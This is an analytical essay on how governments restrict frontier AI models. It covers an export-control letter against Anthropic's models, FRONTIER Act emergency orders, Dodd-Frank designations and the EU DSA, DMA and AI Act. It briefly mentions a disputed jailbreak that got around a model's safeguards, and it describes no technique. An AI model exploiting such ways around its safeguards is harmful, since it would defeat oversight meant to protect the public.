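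A more basic objection is that chatting with a model may not be an export. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Someone who asks Fable a question sees its answer, but not its weights, architecture or source code. The bureau explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not by itself a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Rozenshtein notes that this suggests members thought existing law did not cover it. Anthropic could also invoke an exception for widely distributed software.

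Commerce could point out that a foreign employee who handles the weights themselves probably does receive controlled technology. For ordinary users, the department could argue that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training on the answers, a danger Anthropic itself has often warned about. The Harvard essay answers with an analogy. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from the finished program a computer runs, yet giving a foreigner that program in the United States is not an export under this rule.

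Rozenshtein suggests a different legal basis, that some of a model's answers might be controlled technology if they contain information needed to build, for example, hacking tools. But the letter restricted the models, not particular answers. The Trump administration had rescinded the Biden-era rule that would have put model weights on the export control list, so the directive could not rely on that rule. Rozenshtein still considers the legal basis plausible on its face, while the Harvard essay calls it novel and uncertain. Legion Legaltech, a company, challenged the directive in a federal court in Washington on June 23.

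The episode may have influenced companies that received no letter. On June 26 OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and by July 8 the administration had cleared a broad release. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that export controls were an implicit threat to OpenAI, which made the "voluntary" framework voluntary in name only. OpenAI confirmed the request, but the threat's influence on its decision is an inference. The progressive think tank accepts that acting against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It mainly objects that the government exercised this power in near-total secrecy and without explicit authority from Congress.

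### The Pentagon's case against the company

The Defense Department has been trying since February 2026 to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The designation would apply to the company rather than to a model, and concerns whether the government can safely depend on it as a supplier. It would not stop the public from using Anthropic's products. According to the Center for American Progress, the department acted after Anthropic tried to negotiate the terms of a contract for AI services on classified systems. OpenAI signed a contract for such services the next day.

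Rozenshtein considers this attempt legally dubious, unlike the export letter. Anthropic was still fighting the attempt in court in June, and the administration was still defending it in federal court in August. The two actions came from different departments under different laws, but each has made it harder to judge the motives behind the other.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), as introduced in July, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This roughly means a present or impending risk of harm on the scale that California's SB 53 treats as catastrophic. The Secretary could open a case without a request. A licensed verification organisation that found such a risk at a very large developer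 would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

The Secretary would begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. Before issuing it, the Secretary would give the developer notice and a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger was too pressing, which the Secretary would have to explain in writing. The provisional order would take effect when the developer received it and lapse after at most 45 days. A final order would require a written finding that sets out the facts and reasons. The final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it by making a new finding on current facts.

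Suppose a developer receives a provisional order on March 1. It has until March 11 to request an expedited hearing, and if it waits until then, the Secretary has until April 10 to decide. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order and must give the developer all the information behind it. If the Secretary still thinks the model is dangerous, the Secretary must issue a final order by April 15, when the provisional order lapses. A final order issued that day would last until July 14, so the model could be unavailable for 135 days before the Secretary had to make a second finding.

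Courts can review only the final order, except on constitutional claims. The burden of proof matters less in court than at the hearing, which an officer chosen by the Secretary may conduct. Judges could set a final order aside only if it was arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, and the order would normally stay in force during review. Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days. Under the bill, a provisional order could have covered that whole period and then lapsed, and no court could have reviewed whether the evidence justified it.

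The table compares the bill with the two procedures that the government has used or established.

| Step | Executive Order 14409 | June 12 letter | FRONTIER emergency order, July text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | Developer can ask | Commerce, after a partner's report | Secretary, sometimes after a referral |
| Evidence | Classified benchmark | Disputed jailbreak | Technical assessment if the Secretary has published relevant methods; a provisional order can come first |
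| Hearing | None | No formal hearing; officials say they first asked for a fix | On request, within 30 days |
| Criteria | Secret threshold | Broad export provisions | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Reasons | None required | Little explanation | Preliminary basis, then a written finding |
| Date of effect | Not specified | At once | On delivery to the developer |
| Publication | None required | Confidential until the press obtained it | Final orders, with redactions; Congress gets every order within three days |
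| Review | No right created by the order | Lawsuit over the meaning of "export" | One federal court in Washington, then appeal |
| Ending | No rule | Access restored July 1 | Expiry, or withdrawal once the risk has passed |

The July bill would also have made these orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could have sued over any other restriction imposed substantially for that reason. The bill might not have prevented the June letter, though, because the letter cited military-intelligence uses and the government could have argued that it was acting for a different reason.

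Hashim and colleagues do not describe the procedure for blocking a model under Trahan's revised bill, so it is unclear whether the bill still contains the 45-day and 90-day limits, the burden of proof and the rules on court review. The rival SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt models almost immediately, although most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months.

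### What designation can do that a trigger cannot

An authority that designates models can respond to facts that emerge after training. If Sacks's account is right, Fable became dangerous because someone found a way around its safeguards. Its training compute did not change with that discovery, so a compute threshold could not have registered the change in risk.

Designation can also cover dangerous models trained with little compute. A benchmark of hacking ability could identify a model that was good at breaking into networks even if its training had used far fewer than 10^26 operations. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders lack much of this advantage because they apply only to models above that compute threshold and, unless the Secretary decides otherwise, to later models built or trained from one that an order names. An order could not cover a small model that a company had developed independently,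 even if the model posed an imminent danger.

Secret evidence is another reason to let an official decide. An intelligence agency may learn that foreign hackers are using a model but be unable to say so publicly without exposing its source. A published hacking benchmark could also show attackers which skills the government fears most. The July bill allows classified annexes for Congress and redactions in published orders, but its hearing rules would give the developer all the information the Secretary relied on, with no stated exception for secrets. The Secretary might then have to choose between revealing a source and leaving out the best evidence. One solution would be to let lawyers with security clearance see the evidence on the developer's behalf.

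The government could keep evidence such as test questions secret while publishing its criteria and letting outside assessors with clearance check its findings. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a model that posed unacceptable risks. Rozenshtein recounts that Amodei wanted such decisions to draw on third-party assessments and to include protection against political favouritism.

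An authority can also test a model and decide not to designate it if it is harmless. California's automatic trigger, by contrast, treats a chatbot trained with 2 × 10^26 operations as a frontier model even if it is poor at every dangerous task. But designation requires someone to test each large model, and if a model is wrongly judged harmless, its developer may have no duty to re-examine it.

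## What financial and platform regulation show about the two routes

Regulators of banks, insurers and online platforms have used automatic triggers and designations for years. The US Dodd-Frank Act, passed in July 2010 after the 2008 financial crisis, is the closest parallel to the choice facing AI legislators because it used a trigger for banks and designation for other financial companies.

### Banks above $50 billion

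Under Dodd-Frank, a bank holding company came under stricter federal standards once its total assets reached $50 billion, without any official having to find that it was dangerous. The standards covered capital, liquidity, stress tests (simulations of how a bank would fare in a severe recession) and plans for an orderly bankruptcy. Banks already reported their assets to the Federal Reserve every quarter, so anyone could see which ones the law covered. AI developers do not regularly publish their training compute.

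The status was automatic, but the Federal Reserve did not adopt its main set of standards until February 2014, and banks did not have to start complying until January 2015, four and a half years after the Act. In May 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide which standards to apply to banks with at least $100 billion.

Silicon Valley Bank had passed $50 billion in 2017, so the change released it. It then grew quickly, and its assets passed $100 billion in late 2020. But the Federal Reserve measured size as an average over four quarters, which did not reach that level until 2021, and then gave banks time to prepare. The Federal Reserve's review, published in April 2023, found that the bank would have faced its first supervisory stress test in 2024, more than three years after its assets first passed $100 billion. The bank collapsed in March 2023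 with about $209 billion in assets. An earlier test might not have saved it, since the official scenarios of the time assumed falling interest rates and the bank failed because rates rose. Still, a transition period that seems short for a bank could last longer than an AI model stays in commercial use.

### Four designations, and how long they took

Insurers, lenders and other companies that are not banks came under the same kind of supervision only if the Financial Stability Oversight Council designated them. The council has ten voting members, mostly the heads of financial regulators, and the Treasury Secretary chairs it. A designation needs two-thirds of the votes, including the Secretary's. The council must find that distress at the company, or the nature of its activities, "could pose a threat to the financial stability of the United States".

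Under its 2012 guidance, the council worked in three stages. It first picked out companies that had at least $50 billion in assets and met at least one other numerical threshold, such as $20 billion in debt. It then studied those companies using public and regulatory information. At that time it told nobody about either stage, so a company learned of its case only when it reached the third stage, where it could submit evidence and ask for a hearing.

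The council used the power four times, against companies that Paul, Weiss (2016) lists as AIG, GE Capital, Prudential Financial and MetLife.

| Company | Designated | Time since the Act | How it ended | Time designated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | July 8, 2013 | 36 months | Council rescinded it, September 2017 | 51 months |
| GE Capital | July 8, 2013 | 36 months | Council rescinded it, June 2016 | 36 months |
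| Prudential | September 19, 2013 | 38 months | Council rescinded it, October 2018 | 61 months |
| MetLife | December 18, 2014 | 53 months | Court rescinded it, March 2016 | 15 months |

The first three companies reached the final stage in the autumn of 2012 and waited roughly eight to eleven months for a decision. MetLife waited 17 months, during which it met the council's staff 12 times and submitted more than 21,000 pages. The council then voted nine to one to designate it.

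Even then, the Federal Reserve had not written most of the new duties. It could begin supervising a designated company, but it did not issue tailored standards for GE Capital until July 2015, two years after the company's designation. It proposed standards for the insurers in 2016 and never finished them, so AIG, Prudential and MetLife all left the regime without facing the capital rules that were a main reason for designating them.

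### Why MetLife won

Only MetLife sued. The law limited the court to deciding whether the designation was "arbitrary and capricious", and judges applying that standard usually defer to the agency. In *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, Judge Rosemary Collyer (2016) nevertheless ordered the council to rescind the designation, although she rejected MetLife's argument that its large foreign business put it outside the Act.

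Her main objection was that the council had departed from its own guidance without admitting it. The guidance sorted the evidence into six categories. Three of them, size, interconnectedness and the difficulty of replacing the company's services, would indicate how far its distress might spread. The other three, debt, reliance on short-term funding and weak existing regulation, would indicate how vulnerable it was to distress. In MetLife's case, the council used all six to estimate the effects of distress and refused to assess how likely distress was. It could have changed its approach if it had acknowledged the change and given good reasons, but its lawyers denied that there had been any change.

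The guidance also defined a threat to financial stability as an impairment of markets severe enough to do "significant damage" to the economy. Collyer found that the council had assumed this damage without showing how it would happen. For example, the council said that holders of $30.6 billion in MetLife-backed securities "could" lose money, but did not estimate how much they would lose or which of them would then have to sell other assets. It also would not subtract $48.7 billion to allow for collateral. The council replied that creditors who seized and sold collateral could push down prices for everyone else. Collyer answered that the council had not quantified either effect.

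Collyer's other ground was that the council had not weighed what designation would cost MetLife, which the council had said the law did not require. She relied on *Michigan v. EPA*, a Supreme Court decision from the previous year, which held that an agency directed to regulate where "appropriate" cannot ignore cost. Dodd-Frank required the council to consider any other "risk-related factors" it thought appropriate, and the council had never answered MetLife's argument that billions of dollars in compliance costs could themselves weaken the company.

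The government appealed, but the Trump administration dropped the case in January 2018, so no higher court ruled on the reasoning. The cost ruling was controversial, but the demand for a prediction would trouble an AI authority most. The law professors Schwarcz and Zaring, who defend the council in *Regulation by Threat*, observe that regulators who had Lehman Brothers' balance sheet in 2008 still failed to foresee what its bankruptcy would do within days. An official asked to estimate the damage from a model's hacking skills would have even less history to go on.

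The ruling may also give authorities a reason to publish less about their criteria. MetLife won largely because the council had published detailed criteria that a judge could compare with its decision. The White House framework for covered frontier models is unpublished, and the order behind it gives developers no right to sue, so nobody could bring a case like MetLife's against it.

### The council's guidance since 2018

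The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) has not designated a company in more than a decade, as American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation* notes, although the statute still lets it do so. The council has repeatedly rewritten its guidance. In 2019, under President Trump, it committed to addressing risky activities across an industry before considering individual companies, weighing costs against benefits, and assessing how likely a company was to get into distress. In 2023, under President Biden, it dropped these commitments in its *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations*.

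In March 2026 the council proposed to bring them back. The proposal, published in the Federal Register (2026), would also raise the threshold for a threat from events that could "substantially impair" the financial system's support for the economy to an impairment that could inflict "severe damage" on the economy. Before designating a company, the council would identify steps that the company or its existing regulators could take to remove the danger. Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026) concludes that the proposal would make the path to designation longer and narrower.

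On July 15, the council heard a summary of the public comments on the proposed guidance and said it would keep working on the text, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting on July 15, 2026* (2026). The news site Newsroom America carried the official account of the council's next reported meeting as *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026). That account mentions votes on a budget and on minutes, but none on the guidance.

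### Whether the threat of designation was enough

The council has designated four companies and lost once in court, and no company remains under supervision. That record is poor by the usual measure, but Schwarcz and Zaring think this measure misses the purpose of the power, which is deterrence. They argue that designation is expensive, so companies that fear it will avoid the most dangerous strategies. In their view, the council should not be judged on how accurately it separates companies that endanger the financial system from those that do not, because nobody can draw that line precisely. They add that vague criteria help, because a company that knew exactly where the line was could arrange its business to stay just below it.

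The paper's evidence is that companies changed. GE Capital cut its assets by 52%, from $549 billion to $265 billion, and largely stopped relying on short-term funding. AIG sold nearly $100 billion of assets and halved its workforce from its 2008 peak. MetLife announced the sale of a large part of its American retail business. When the court ruled for MetLife, its shares rose about 5% and Prudential's 1.6%, so investors evidently thought the status was costly. The threat of designation also put pressure on other regulators, who risked losing authority to the Federal Reserve. The paper cites the Securities and Exchange Commission's new rules on money market funds as an example.

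This evidence is weaker than it looks, because GE Capital, AIG and MetLife all made their cuts at least partly after the council had designated them. Their cuts therefore show the effect of designation more than the effect of the threat. AIG had also been selling businesses since its government rescue in 2008, and GE's management had its own reasons to leave finance. To test the effect of the threat, researchers would need to study companies the council never designated, comparing those that had reason to fear designation with similar ones that did not. Schwarcz and Zaring also report that the Congressional Research Service could not confirm that the council was more likely to designate companies that posed greater threats, although it found the case for designating each company plausible on its own. If companies cannot tell what attracts designation, they may give up harmless activities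 and keep dangerous ones.

The argument applies only partly to AI. A lender knows how much short-term debt it has and can reduce it, but a developer may not know which dangerous skills a training run will produce. The threat of designation therefore cannot easily steer developers away from those skills, though it could encourage better testing and stronger safeguards. There is also no established AI regulator that an authority could push to act by threatening to take over its work. Nobody has carried out the threat of designation since 2014, so it probably deters few companies in either industry.

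### Staying just below a threshold

A published threshold can encourage firms to stay just below it. New York Community Bancorp ended 2015 with $50.3 billion in assets, slightly above the $50 billion threshold for stricter regulation. Because the law used a four-quarter average, the bank could still avoid the stricter rules, and it ended the next two years with $48.9 billion and $49.1 billion. At the end of 2018, after Congress had raised the threshold, it had $51.9 billion.

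In *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (2023), Alvero, Ando and Xiao used this behaviour to estimate what regulation costs banks. They compared the actual sizes of American banks with the distribution expected if Dodd-Frank's thresholds at $10 billion and $50 billion did not exist. A cluster just below a threshold means that some banks gave up growth to avoid the rules, and the more they gave up, the more the rules must have cost them. The estimated costs were substantial, but well below those the banks reported.

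The best-known study of the kind concerns France, where many labour laws begin to apply when a firm has 50 employees. Among other things, the firm must set up a works council and follow a more demanding procedure for large redundancies. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen examined French firms from 1995 to 2007 in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016). The number of firms normally declines smoothly as size increases, but in France it bulges just below 50 employees and drops sharply at 50.

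In the paper's model, more talented managers run larger firms. A manager who would otherwise employ slightly more than 50 people stays at 49, while one who would employ several hundred accepts the cost of the rules. Based on the size of the bulge at 49 and the shortage of firms above it, the rules were estimated to cost the same as a 2.3% tax on labour. The estimated total loss was 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely to absorb the cost. Much of the harm therefore depended on France's labour market, not just on the threshold.

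Some of the bulge just below 50 employees may come from how firms report their size. In *L'impact des seuils de 10, 20 et 50 salariés sur la taille des entreprises françaises* (2010), Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier compared several official sources. The drop at 50 was clear in tax data, where firms stated their own headcount, but much fainter in payroll declarations that listed individual employees. Some firms were apparently underreporting their headcount rather than staying small.

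Both kinds of avoidance are possible with training compute, and both could be easier. A firm that shrinks from 52 employees to 49 loses about 6% of its staff, while a developer that shortens a training run from 1.05 × 10^26 operations to 0.99 × 10^26 gives up about 6% of its compute, which would make the model only very slightly worse. Undercounting would be easier still while the rules on recomputation and data preparation remain unsettled, and there is no equivalent of payroll records to check the developer's figure against. The incentive to stay below a threshold depends on the burden of crossing it. A French firm near the line faces a permanent cost that is large relative to its payroll, whereas California's transparency duties cost little compared with a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A law that required approval before release would give developers a much stronger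 reason to stay below its threshold.

### The Digital Services Act: a number, then a decision

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 regulates online services such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines. Its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These services must submit to independent audits, give researchers access to data, and assess and reduce the risks they pose, for example to elections and children.

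A service that passes 45 million users enters this tier only when the European Commission adopts a decision designating it. Services publish their user numbers every six months, and the duties start four months after the Commission notifies the company. A service leaves the tier after a full year below the threshold.

Designation has been quick for most services. The first user counts were due on February 17, 2023, and the Commission designated 19 services on April 25, 67 days later. Their duties began at the end of August, about six months after the counts. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* puts the current total at 28.

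Designating ChatGPT took far longer. According to Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature averaged 120.4 million monthly users in the EU, well over twice the threshold, and a Commission spokesperson confirmed that officials were considering designation. The Commission designated ChatGPT ten months later, on August 31, 2026. Stanciuc's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026) puts its monthly users at about 159 million by then. ChatGPT has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, so its stricter duties will begin about 15 months after the disclosure.

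The difficulty was deciding whether a chatbot that writes its own answers is a "search engine", which the law describes as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites, rather than counting its users. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, say that they had argued for this classification in 2023, and that OpenAI's reports had treated ChatGPT as subject to the basic rules for search engines since 2024. An automatic trigger would have raised the same question, but OpenAI would have had to answer it in October 2025 and bear the risk of being wrong. Because the law uses designation, the Commission's decision was what legal theory calls constitutive, and OpenAI owed none of the stricter duties while officials considered the question.

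The designation covers ChatGPT's search function, not the models behind it. User numbers suit a law about the spread of illegal or harmful content, because the harm grows with the audience. They would be a poor guide to the dangers that frontier AI laws address. A model could pose those dangers with almost no users by this measure, for example if a company uses it only internally or sells it to a few hundred hackers.

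### How European courts treat the count

The online fashion retailer Zalando challenged its designation by disputing its user count. Zalando sells its own stock and hosts other sellers, but only the hosting makes it a platform. About 83 million people used the site each month. Zalando estimated from its partners' share of sales that only about 31 million counted as users of the platform part, which would have left it below the threshold. In September 2025 the EU's General Court dismissed the case. Zalando could not show which visitors had seen other sellers' offers, so the Commission could treat all 83 million as having seen them.

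Under the ruling, a company bears the consequences of its own poor records. If a court applied the same reasoning to training compute, a developer could exclude operations only if its logs separated them from the rest. South Korea's draft notice appears more lenient, since it includes an undefined exemption for immaterial computation.

Amazon challenged the threshold itself and lost in November 2025. It argued that marketplaces do not pose the systemic risks that the Act targets, so covering them because of their size infringed its freedom to do business and treated it unequally. The General Court held that the legislature had considerable latitude and could reasonably conclude that a very large marketplace might spread illegal products widely. A threshold can therefore survive in EU law even if it covers some fairly harmless services. American AI developers who challenged a compute threshold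 as over-inclusive would be arguing under a different constitution, but they would also face judges reluctant to redraw a legislature's line.

In September 2025 Meta and TikTok won a procedural challenge to the Commission's decisions on the fees that designated services pay for their own supervision. The General Court annulled the decisions because it found that the Commission should have adopted its method for counting users as a general rule, through a delegated act, rather than in individual fee decisions. The ruling did not affect the companies' designations.

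### The Digital Markets Act: a presumption that a company can contest

The Digital Markets Act, also from 2022, aims at market power. It places duties on "gatekeepers", companies that control an important route between businesses and their customers. A gatekeeper must have a significant impact on the EU market, run a service that is an important gateway, and hold an entrenched position. Since these conditions call for judgement, the Act lets numbers stand in for them. The law presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it has:

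- EU revenue of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or a market value of at least €75 billion, and offers the service in at least three member states;
- at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for that service, in each of the last three years.

A company that meets these thresholds must notify the Commission within two months. The Commission then has 45 working days to designate it, and the duties begin six months after designation. The first notifications were due by July 3, 2023, and the Commission designated six companies and 22 of their services in early September. The duties applied from March 7, 2024, about eight months after the notification deadline.

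The company can attach a rebuttal to its notification, but its arguments must "manifestly call into question" the presumption. If they do, the Commission may accept them or open an investigation that should take about five months. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, tested this standard in *Bytedance v Commission* (T-1077/23). It met the thresholds on users and market value, but argued that most of its value came from China and that its European revenue was below €7.5 billion. It also said that TikTok was a challenger to Facebook and Instagram, and that users could easily use several apps at once.

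The General Court ruled against ByteDance in July 2024, eight months after it sued. The court held that a company has to show with a high degree of plausibility that the presumption does not fit its case. It found that ByteDance's worldwide value reflected its ability to invest in Europe and to profit from its users there, wherever the money came from. It also found that TikTok was no longer merely a challenger, because it had reached about half the size of Facebook and Instagram within a few years and had kept growing after Meta and YouTube copied its short videos. The court found some errors in the Commission's reasoning but held that they did not affect the result.

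The Commission accepted other companies' rebuttals for Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser without a full investigation. After investigating, it also chose not to designate Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing, Edge and advertising service, and later the social network X. Several of these services were large in absolute terms but small beside their main rivals. Apple's iPadOS fell short of the user thresholds, but the Commission still designated it in April 2024, after an investigation of nearly eight months, because business users depended on it.

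The EU AI Act uses a similar combination of presumption, rebuttal and designation. Market power usually builds up over years and lasts, so the Digital Markets Act can wait for three years of figures and then allow six months to comply. A new AI model, however, may be most dangerous in its first weeks, before anyone has learned what it can do or fixed the software flaws it can find.

### The delays compared

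For the European laws, the table shows the delay from when companies reported their figures to when the duties began. The first batch accounts for most designations under each act, so its delay is also the median. For the American council, the table shows only the final stage, from notice to decision, because the Federal Reserve never finished the main duties for three of the four companies.

| Regime | Route | Median delay | Challenges | Outcomes |
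|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dodd-Frank, large banks | Trigger based on assets | None for the status, but years for some duties | Some banks stayed just below the threshold | Congress raised the threshold from $50 billion to $250 billion in 2018 |
| Dodd-Frank, other companies | Designation by the council | About 10 months; 17 for MetLife | One lawsuit, by MetLife | MetLife won; the council released the other three by October 2018 |
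| Digital Services Act | User threshold, then designation | About 6 months; about 15 for ChatGPT | Zalando on the count, Amazon on the threshold | Both lost in the General Court; 28 services designated |
| Digital Markets Act | Presumption, rebuttal, then designation | About 8 months | ByteDance on the strength of its rebuttal | ByteDance lost; the Commission accepted rebuttals for several other services |

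## The European combination of presumption, rebuttal and designation

A company that meets the thresholds in the Digital Markets Act has no gatekeeper duties until the European Commission designates it. Under the AI Act, by contrast, a general-purpose model becomes a systemic-risk model as soon as it meets the Act's condition, and its developer owes the duties even if no official has noticed that the model qualifies. The Commission can also designate models that the automatic rule misses. Both routes lead to the same status, but the Act does not make clear which applies when the Commission designates a model that its developer should have reported.

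### Two conditions and a presumption

The Act places its duties on the "provider" of a model, roughly the company that develops it, or has it developed, and offers it in the EU under its own name. In general, providers of general-purpose models must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

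Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, from an online edition of the Act as of July 27, 2026, a general-purpose model "shall be classified" as a systemic-risk model if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Passing 10^25 FLOP of training compute only creates a presumption that a model has them.

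The European Commission's *Article 52* sets out the procedure for notices, rebuttals and designations. The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus law, but the online edition shows no changes to either article.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies these provisions. The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. In the Commission's view, the threshold for high-impact capabilities rises as the best models improve, so a model that would have qualified in 2025 might not qualify if a company finished it in 2027.

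### A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations

Suppose a company decides on January 11, 2027 to train a model with 3 × 10^25 operations. It has to reserve the chips well in advance, so the Commission expects it to estimate the total before the main training run begins. Once the company knows the model will pass 10^25 operations, it has two weeks to notify the Commission. In this example, the notice is due before training starts. The table assumes the company trains for 90 days at a steady pace and attaches a rebuttal to its notice.

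| Date in 2027 | Event | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| January 11 | The company settles its training plan | The two weeks for giving notice begin |
| January 25 | The company sends notice and a rebuttal | The Commission must assess the arguments |
| February 1 | Training starts | The model's "lifecycle" begins |
| March 3 | The count passes 10^25 | The presumption applies and the duties begin |
| May 2 | Training ends | None |
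| June 1 | The company releases the model | No change in its systemic-risk status |
| June 15 | The Commission decides on the rebuttal | Acceptance ends the status that day; rejection confirms it from March 3 |

According to *Recital 112*, one of the Act's explanatory paragraphs, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, one reason for such early notice is that the authorities will find it harder to secure compliance once the company has published the model's weights.

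The notice must state the estimated compute to two significant figures, here 3.0 × 10^25, and explain how the company estimated it. The Commission accepts estimates that the provider judges to be accurate within 30%. Here, even a figure 30% lower, 2.1 × 10^25, would be above the threshold. But a company that estimates 9.0 × 10^24 could, within the same margin, have used 1.17 × 10^25, so it could follow the guidelines, send no notice and still have a model above the threshold. The Commission therefore expects such companies to keep tracking their compute. They must do so even after release, because the Commission treats all of a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model.

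The European Commission also answers some questions about which operations count that California's SB 53 leaves open. A provider must count the operations used to generate non-public training data, including examples it then discards. It does not have to count recalculation done to save memory, experiments whose results it discards, or the training of a larger model from which it distils a smaller one. Recalculation could raise the first run of the 400-billion-parameter model in the Californian example to 1.28 × 10^26 operations, but the European count for that run would stay at 9.6 × 10^25.

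### What a rebuttal has to show

Under Article 52(2), the company may contest the presumption in its notification with "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks. The most direct argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. The company must supply the evidence, and the Commission asks whether its arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. ByteDance failed to meet this standard under the Digital Markets Act.

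In January the company has no finished model to test, so it has to rely on forecasts, such as benchmark scores extrapolated from smaller models. The Commission strongly advises providers to add any other information relevant to capability, including the model's architecture, its training data and the tools it will use. The Commission then judges whether the model is among the most advanced at the time of the notice, partly by how far its compute exceeds the threshold.

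Epoch AI estimates GPT-6 Astra's compute at about 31 times what this model will use, which helps the company's case. But Anthropic has disclosed that some of its frontier models used no more than 10^26 operations, so officials would have reason to distrust an argument based only on compute. Forecast benchmark scores would probably matter more than compute.

Before rejecting a rebuttal, the Commission must send the company a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file. The Commission must give reasons for its decision, whether it accepts or rejects the company's arguments. Unlike the Digital Markets Act, Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision.

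### Duties while the rebuttal is pending

The European Commission states that presenting a rebuttal does not suspend the duties. If the Commission decides on June 15, the company has owed the duties since March 3 whatever the outcome. The duties continue if the Commission rejects the rebuttal; if it accepts, they end only when the company learns of the decision.

A company therefore cannot delay its obligations by filing a weak rebuttal. If the Commission is slow to decide, a company with a strong case must meanwhile carry out a full risk assessment of a model that the Commission may later agree did not need one.

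The rule on acceptance is hard to reconcile with Article 51. If the company proves that its model never had high-impact capabilities, the model never met the first condition. Yet under the guidelines, the company could still be in breach for something it failed to do in April. A court might decide instead that a successful rebuttal removes the status from the beginning. The guidelines fit Article 51 better if the company concedes the capabilities and argues only that they create no systemic risk, since the model then did meet the condition.

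After the Commission accepts a company's rebuttal, the company must notify it again if the relevant facts change substantially or if the company learns that the decision rested on misleading or substantially incomplete information. The Commission can then reverse its decision, and it can still designate the model separately.

### A model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations

A second company trains a model with 50 billion active parameters on about 17 trillion tokens. This takes roughly 5 × 10^24 operations, half the European threshold, so the presumption does not apply. Article 52(1) still requires notice of any model that meets the first condition, which seems to include a small model that matches the best ones. The Commission's view is that, until it adopts further tests, only the compute threshold and its rule on modified models trigger the duty to notify, so the second company would not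 have to report its model.

The Commission can still designate the model, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises on enforcement. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII. As the annex stood in May 2026, Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* lists seven:

- the number of parameters;
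- the quality or size of the data set;
- training compute, or related measures such as cost, time or energy;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
- benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use;
- its reach in the internal market;
- the number of registered end users.

The annex does not weight these criteria or set a minimum score. The first three would not make the second model stand out. The case for designating it might rest on evaluations showing that it finds software flaws as well as the leading models and can work for hours without help. If at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, the annex presumes that its reach gives it a high impact on the market. That presumption settles only one of the seven criteria, so reaching 10,000 users does not alone make a model a systemic-risk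 model.

It is less clear whether the Commission could designate a model that is widely used but lacks high-impact capabilities. Article 51 allows a decision based on "capabilities or an impact", and Recital 111 treats a significant market impact due to reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. But Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as specific to those capabilities. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot override its articles, so the provider would have a serious argument against designation.

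An Annex XIII designation is not retroactive. If the second company learns of the decision on March 1, 2027, its systemic-risk duties begin that day. The earliest it can request reassessment is September 1, six months later, and it must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. The Commission must consider the request but can decline to reassess the model. If it reassesses the model and maintains the designation, the company must wait another six months before asking again.

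Because the standard is relative, the release of much better models could be a new reason for reassessment. A mistake in the original benchmark results probably would not qualify, because it existed when the Commission made its decision, so the provider would need to challenge the designation in court. Only providers of models that the Commission designated under Annex XIII can request reassessment under Article 52. The provider of the first model, which acquired its status through the presumption, has no equivalent procedure, although that model could become outdated just as quickly.

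### Recording a status or creating it

Suppose the first company never sends its notice. Its model passes 10^25 operations on March 3, and the Commission finds out and designates the model on October 1. Under Article 52(1), if the Commission becomes aware of a model "presenting systemic risks" of which it has not been notified, "it may decide ...". But under Article 51 the model seems to have had that status since March. In legal theory, the October decision could be declaratory, recording a status the model already had, or constitutive, giving the model that status.

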